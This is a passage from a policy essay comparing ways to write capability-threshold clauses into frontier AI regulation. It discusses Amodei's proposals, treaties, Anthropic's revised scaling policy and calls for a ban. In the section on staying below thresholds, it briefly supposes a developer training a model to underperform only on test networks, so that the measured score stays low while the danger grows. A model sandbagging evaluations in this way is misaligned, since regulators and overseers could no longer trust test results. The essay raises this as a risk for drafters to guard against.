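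The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But the French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions, as *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) points out. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The French group CeSIA thinks the call has no means of enforcement (reported in Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The call could still be useful, because governments need comparable evaluations before they can agree on any threshold.

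| Proposal | Quantity | Decider | Consequence | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A significant gain in capability | An agency may lengthen the wait | No use of the model to improve future ones for 60 to 90 days | Mostly automatic |
| Amodei's power to block | Capability, compared with safeguards | A qualified agency such as CAISSI | No training or deployment until the safeguards match | Delegated |
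| Conditional treaty, 2024 | Closeness to loss of control | AI safety institutes | States halt unsafe training | Automatic |
| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Training compute, then audit results | A network of institutes | Strict oversight, then a possible pause | Automatic, then delegated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Whatever the standards come to specify | Governments, led by the United States | Common standards, with no licence required | Discretionary |
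| Paris call | Results of independent evaluations | Each signatory | Published results and incident reports | Discretionary |

Only the 2025 version of the treaty clearly has a governance threshold. When a model reaches that version's compute threshold, the institutes start to oversee checks that the developer might otherwise have run itself. Under the 2024 version, governments only have to halt training when a model crosses the threshold. Amodei's law would change who writes and checks the rules when Congress passed it. If a model later crossed the law's threshold, only the developer's obligations would change, as with the limits that OpenAI proposed in November. OpenAI's American-led standards would change who governs standards as soon as other governments accepted them, regardless of what models could do by then. The Paris call commits its signatories to some new practices and leaves existing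 standards bodies in charge.

Amodei's plan has one partial exception. His law would apply only to frontier companies, so a company that grew enough to meet the definition would come under government tests and outside evaluators for the first time. For that company, the definition would work like a governance threshold, so it needs as much care as the capability thresholds.

### The argument for deciding in advance

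The argument for an automatic clause has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will affect.
2. Delay after a crossing is costly.
3. A body that is free to decide will delay.
4. The consequence should therefore be fixed now.

The first premise is plausible when several companies have a similar chance of reaching the threshold first. Suppose a clause is worth 4 to every company, because it protects them all from a reckless rival, and costs 9 to whichever company crosses first. A company with a probability $p$ of being first gains from signing if

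$$4 > 9p$$

which means a chance below 44 per cent. Three equal rivals would all sign, since each has a chance of one in three. If one of them pulled ahead and raised its chance to a half, it would refuse.

Frontier AI may already be past that point. Alberto observed in September, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic could each estimate its chance of being first at about half, and on these numbers neither should want a clause. Yet both are asking for limits, perhaps because they value protection more highly than the example assumes, or because they expect the rules to burden their rivals more. Their public statements can't show which explanation is right, because a company would give the same reasons in either case.

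Governments think they know which side a limit would affect. President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

An early agreement may also be easy to reach because nobody expects it to matter soon. AGI seemed far away when OpenAI and Microsoft made their commercial terms depend on it. Once billions of dollars depended on a finding that AGI had been reached, they replaced most of the clause with fixed dates. Their case supports the premise that early agreement is easier, but it also shows that such an agreement may not last until the threshold is crossed.

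The second premise has more support. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company's model crosses a threshold and a government debates its response for six months, several companies may have such models before the government decides. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

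The harm a delay does depends on what is delayed. If a developer delays protecting a model's weights and somebody steals them, no later rule can get them back. A six-month delay in replacing a consortium with a public institute as editor of a test will usually matter much less. Developers can also take precautions in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra before it formally classed the model as Critical. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for taking precautions quickly than for transferring authority quickly.

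A body with discretion may delay a change, but it doesn't always. Delay can happen in the Wassenaar Arrangement because any member can block a change. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its November rule on rented chips even though its legal authority was in doubt. How quickly a government acts, and whether it acts at all, can depend on whether it wants the change. An automatic clause is most useful where the people in office when the threshold is reached may not share the drafters' aims.

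However, those same people may also control the finding. If a government doesn't want the consequence and the testing institute answers to that government, the institute can order another round of tests or ask for a larger sample. The delay then comes before the finding instead of after it, so an automatic clause needs a deadline for the finding as well.

Even if all three premises are true, drafters have to know now which response will help later. This is realistic for general measures, such as further tests, a pause or a public report, but much less so for a detailed list of safeguards against abilities that nobody has seen. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that the risks of AI are too poorly understood for polished rules, and that mature research could take decades. He prefers *if-then commitments*, in which companies promise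 to take certain measures if a model gains certain abilities. Companies would adopt rough versions first and keep improving them.

His argument favours committing early, but it also counts against making the details hard to change. A clause could address both points by making a simple protective step automatic and leaving the detailed rules to a delegated body. In the hacking example, the finding could immediately suspend sales of the model that crossed the threshold, while the Institute took 60 days to decide what the other developers had to do.

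### Setting the threshold in the wrong place

An automatic clause with a bad threshold will cause the wrong change, and nobody will have the power to stop it when the threshold is crossed. A dispute about Anthropic's lobbying shows how widely people can disagree about where to set a threshold. Hot Air repeats a complaint that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models by $10^{25}$ operations of training compute, a tenth of California's figure, while today's frontier models use about $10^{27}$. If those figures are right, the draft would cover models trained with a hundredth of the frontier's compute, although Amodei says his rules are for frontier companies.

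Regular review dates are the obvious remedy, if they are frequent enough. Karnofsky suggests judging safety frameworks by how often companies revise them, and by whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. Legislators could apply the same test to a clause. Reviewers who left the number unchanged would then still have to report on the questions left open by the last review.

A positive result on one indicator could trigger further testing, and positive results on two could make the standard compulsory, so that a single faulty test couldn't change the law.

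A further safeguard is to make the automatic change temporary. The hacking standard could become compulsory for a year and then lapse unless parliament renewed it. This lowers the cost of acting too early, and so the amount of evidence needed. Suppose the cost of acting too late, $D$, is 90, and the cost of acting too early, $E$, is 30 for a permanent change but 10 for a temporary one. The probability of a crossing that justifies acting, $E/(E+D)$, is then

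$$\frac{30}{30+90} = 25\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{10}{10+90} = 10\%$$

so a temporary change makes sense on much weaker evidence.

The drawback is that renewal is discretionary. A company that dislikes the rule has a year to lobby against it, and wins if parliament runs out of time. Drafters could instead let the rule continue until parliament votes on whether to keep it. Parliament would then have to end the rule openly, but a mistaken rule might last longer.

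### Staying below the threshold

A developer near a threshold may try to stay just under it. Sometimes this is the result legislators wanted. If a company keeps its model at 58 per cent by removing some of the model's hacking ability, the public is safer than it would have been at 65. It is a problem when the measured score stays low while the danger grows, for example because the company has trained the model to do badly only on the test networks.

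The company may also avoid the test altogether, which would leave an automatic clause without the result it needs to change the rules. The clause should therefore require tests on a schedule and treat a missing result as if the model had crossed the threshold. That would be harsh on a small company that can't afford the tests, so the government might have to pay for them.

Civil liability would reduce the advantage of staying just below the threshold. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule. A developer at 58 per cent would then avoid the compulsory standard but could still be sued. Liability probably works better for ordinary fraud and hacking than for a catastrophe, since a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

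Developers that satisfy a rule's wording but ignore its purpose are harder to deal with. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law separate from its own scaling policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for real use, and he doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. A threshold on a measured result is somewhat safer than a required report, because an outside tester can repeat the measurement.

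### Companies that write their own criteria

Large companies know most about the technology, so they will influence any threshold. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a start-up that makes AI video, who fears that rules for companies with armies of lawyers will let those companies shut others out. Hot Air says that the outside organisations with enough expertise to audit developers are close to Anthropic. Much of the Hot Air column is insinuation about personal relationships, but few people are expert in testing frontier models, and they often know each other.

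Large companies could also push for a rule that is too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, the bill was an October industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's November proposal takes the opposite position on both. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice, but hopes it proves him wrong.

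One of these complaints is that the rules burden small companies, and the other is that they barely restrain large ones. A single bill could have both faults if it set a low compute threshold for paperwork and a high bar for blocking a model. Legislators should therefore consider separately which companies a clause covers and how much it can require them to do.

Automatic clauses are especially exposed to this kind of influence because companies need to win the argument only once, when the clause is drafted, while with a delegated clause they have to keep persuading the agency. But they have the money to do that, and the public usually follows an agency's decisions less closely than a new law. Publishing the tests and allowing comments before any change, as in the hacking example, helps with both kinds of clause.

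### When a company rewrites its own promise

Anthropic's scaling policy shows how a developer can remove a clause before it is triggered. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

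Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests hadn't shown clearly enough whether models had reached the dangerous levels, so the results had done little to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company probably couldn't achieve some of the safeguards required at the highest levels. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

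These reasons are serious, since promising to stop even if competitors don't makes sense mainly if others would follow or if the promiser's own models are most of the danger. But Anthropic could have foreseen most of this in 2023, when it already had competitors and governments were slow. If it had written the condition about competitors into the first version, outsiders would have known how far they could rely on the promise.

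Karnofsky expected companies to try out their early commitments, notice problems and improve them, so by his standard revision is normal and even healthy. But it matters what they revise. A better test or a clearer threshold would have made Anthropic's commitment more workable, whereas version 3.0 removed the unconditional pause that made it burdensome.

Nine months later Anthropic postponed its next training run, though no policy required it to. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A company may therefore act without a binding clause, and may also drop one it has adopted. Amodei presents the new steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Tech Trenches doubts the delay but believes something changed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would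 carry legal risk. Here a legal duty unrelated to AI safety made the claim more credible than a voluntary promise could have.

Amodei now concludes that self-regulation isn't enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk. He wants compulsory rules, as in aviation and medicine. That is a sensible lesson from the policy's history, though some of the best evidence for it is Anthropic's own reversal.

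A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy, but legislators can still do it, as they did when they postponed the EU's high-risk rules days before the deadline. Drafters could let a stricter threshold apply at once, but have a looser one take effect only after a year and never for a model already under test. A company or government could then still correct a mistake, but it couldn't use the correction to exempt a model that was about to cross the threshold. The drawback is that a threshold that is too strict would stay in force for another year.

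### Making a body explain why it did nothing

For delegated clauses, the corresponding risk is that the body makes no decision. Drafters can require it to publish its reasons if it hasn't acted by the deadline, which would make changing the rules easier than leaving them alone. The United States did the reverse with computer exports. The president had to justify each new limit for certain countries to Congress and then wait before applying it, so it was easier to keep the old limit.

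A body can always find reasons, so the duty to give them works only if somebody can challenge them. A court could check whether the body had considered the test results, even if it left the final judgment to the experts. Opponents could also use the reasons later. If an agency declined to act because a model had failed at long attacks, and the next model succeeded, the agency would find it hard to decline again.

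Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, which would provide another remedy for inaction. If states may go further, California could still respond when a federal agency ignores a crossed threshold. Companies dislike this because they may face several sets of rules at once. But if a single national rule overrode state laws, the states couldn't act while the agency hesitated.

### A ban instead of a threshold

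Some critics think threshold clauses are too weak, whatever their form. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

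Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, object to judging models one by one at all. They argue that this must fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will turn out to be. Companies might then continue dangerous work with official approval. METR's trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol gives this argument some support.

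A permanent ban on superintelligence has the same problem, because it is a capability threshold with an automatic and very severe consequence, and someone has to decide whether a model surpasses human abilities. The temporary pause avoids this problem because it would apply to advanced development before any model reached a threshold. It would also shift the burden of delay to companies that wanted to resume, giving them a reason to press for federal rules quickly.

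Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The first reason would not apply to such a pause, so Amodei would have to argue that it was undesirable on the other two alone.

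### Opposition to new powers

Other critics object to giving governments the power to block models at all. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complains that Amodei says a lot about making AI behave well but nothing about the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can set thresholds, choose requirements and block training could favour some companies or punish others for political reasons.

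This objection is weaker against an automatic clause than against a delegated one, because officials have fewer opportunities to abuse their position if the law fixes the test, the threshold value and the consequence. People who distrust regulators but accept that some rule is necessary therefore have a reason to prefer automatic rules, even though such rules are less flexible. People who think no rule is necessary will object to both.

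The objection that American rules would give China the lead applies to every form of the change. Hot Air points out that Amodei's law would bind only American developers, and that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

The earlier table gives a rough idea of how much waiting would slow developers. If AI doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation of models. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace and American developers waited each time, a six-month American lead would be gone after four generations, or about a year and a half. A twelve-month lead would last about three years.

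The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that it partly does, because if American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Amodei also proposes extending the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres. Both effects are hard to measure, so permanently fixing the length of the wait would be risky. An agency could review it as the lead changed, although a government that cared mostly about the race with China would be tempted to shorten the wait just when models were becoming most useful for building their successors.
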